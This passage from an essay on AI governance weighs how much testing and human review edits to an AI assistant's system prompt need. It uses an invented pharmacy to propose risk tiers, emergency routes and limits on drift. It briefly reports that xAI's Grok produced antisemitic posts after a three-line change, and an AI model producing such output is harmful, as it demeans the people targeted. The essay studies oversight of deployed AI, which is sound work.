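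People who want stricter checks reply that small edits have caused large failures that developers didn't foresee. Anthropic's length limit was a single instruction that had passed weeks of internal testing, and xAI blamed three lines for Grok's antisemitic posts. If developers can't tell which edits will have small effects, a rule that exempts small edits will let some dangerous ones through.

These incidents are a strong reason not to judge an edit by its length or its author's confidence. They don't show how often a small edit does damage, because companies publish their failures and not the thousands of edits that caused no trouble. They also don't all support longer testing of prompt edits, since Anthropic found its fault with broader tests and Grok's came from a change in code.

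The argument for light checks is also weaker when a single prompt serves every conversation. A new sentence about refunds is still in the prompt when a customer asks about warfarin, and it may affect how the model follows the safety instructions. The invented pharmacy's handover reduces this risk, because the only safety questions that now reach the optimised prompt are those the code fails to detect. Without such a handover, the team should classify every edit by the worst harm it could do in any conversation that uses the prompt.

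Rollback, meanwhile, only limits harm that someone notices in time. The number of customers affected is roughly

conversations per day × share with the fault × days until rollback

At the invented pharmacy, a fault that gives the wrong refund deadline in 1 of 50 conversations affects about 330 customers if it is found after one day. The pharmacy can write to all of them and repay any money they lost. A dangerous fault in 1 of 40 medicine-safety conversations affects about 350 customers if it is found only when somebody reports an injury six weeks later, and by then those customers may already have taken the tablets.

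### Tiers of evidence

It therefore makes sense to run the automated checks on every edit and save the pharmacist's review for edits that could do serious or lasting harm. A program can score a few thousand stored questions, including the safety slices, and compare fingerprints in about an hour, but the pharmacist's time is limited.

| Invented pharmacy | The pharmacy can undo the effects | The pharmacy cannot undo the effects |
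| --- | --- | --- |
| **Minor harm** | Tone of delivery replies. Automated tests on held-out questions and safety slices, fingerprint check, fast rollback. | Reminder messages to thousands of customers. The same tests, and a person reads a sample before anything goes out. |
| **Serious harm** | Large refunds paid to the wrong people. The same tests, replay with simulated tools, human review and a limited release. | Advice on doses and interactions. All of these, an absolute limit on harmful replies, and the pharmacist's signature. |

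Aircraft systems must likewise meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of a failure, as the Princeton researchers note. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations also ask NIST for tiers. They want stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare, including human oversight and monitoring after release. When the alliance tested how language models recommend houses to buyers, automated scoring missed invented facts and broken prompt templates, which staff found by reading the raw data.

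Sorting edits by field is simple, and companies would find it harder to evade than sorting by their own estimates of harm. But it would put the hypothetical pharmacy's questions about parcels in the same tier as its questions about dosage, because both belong to healthcare. Sorting by consequence is more precise, as long as someone other than the edit's author does it. When the pharmacist isn't sure where an edit belongs, it should go in the higher tier.

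Emergencies need a separate route. If the assistant is already giving dangerous advice, the pharmacist should be able to approve a corrective edit as quickly as a rollback, and the usual tests should follow within days. An end date on each emergency edit would stop the team from using this route to avoid the tests.

Tiers also need a safeguard against gradual decline over many edits. If each edit may raise the rate of harmful replies by as much as 0.2 percentage points over the previous version, ten edits could raise it from 1.2% to 3.2% without breaking the rule. The team should also compare each new version with one fixed reference version, and apply the absolute limit whatever the result.
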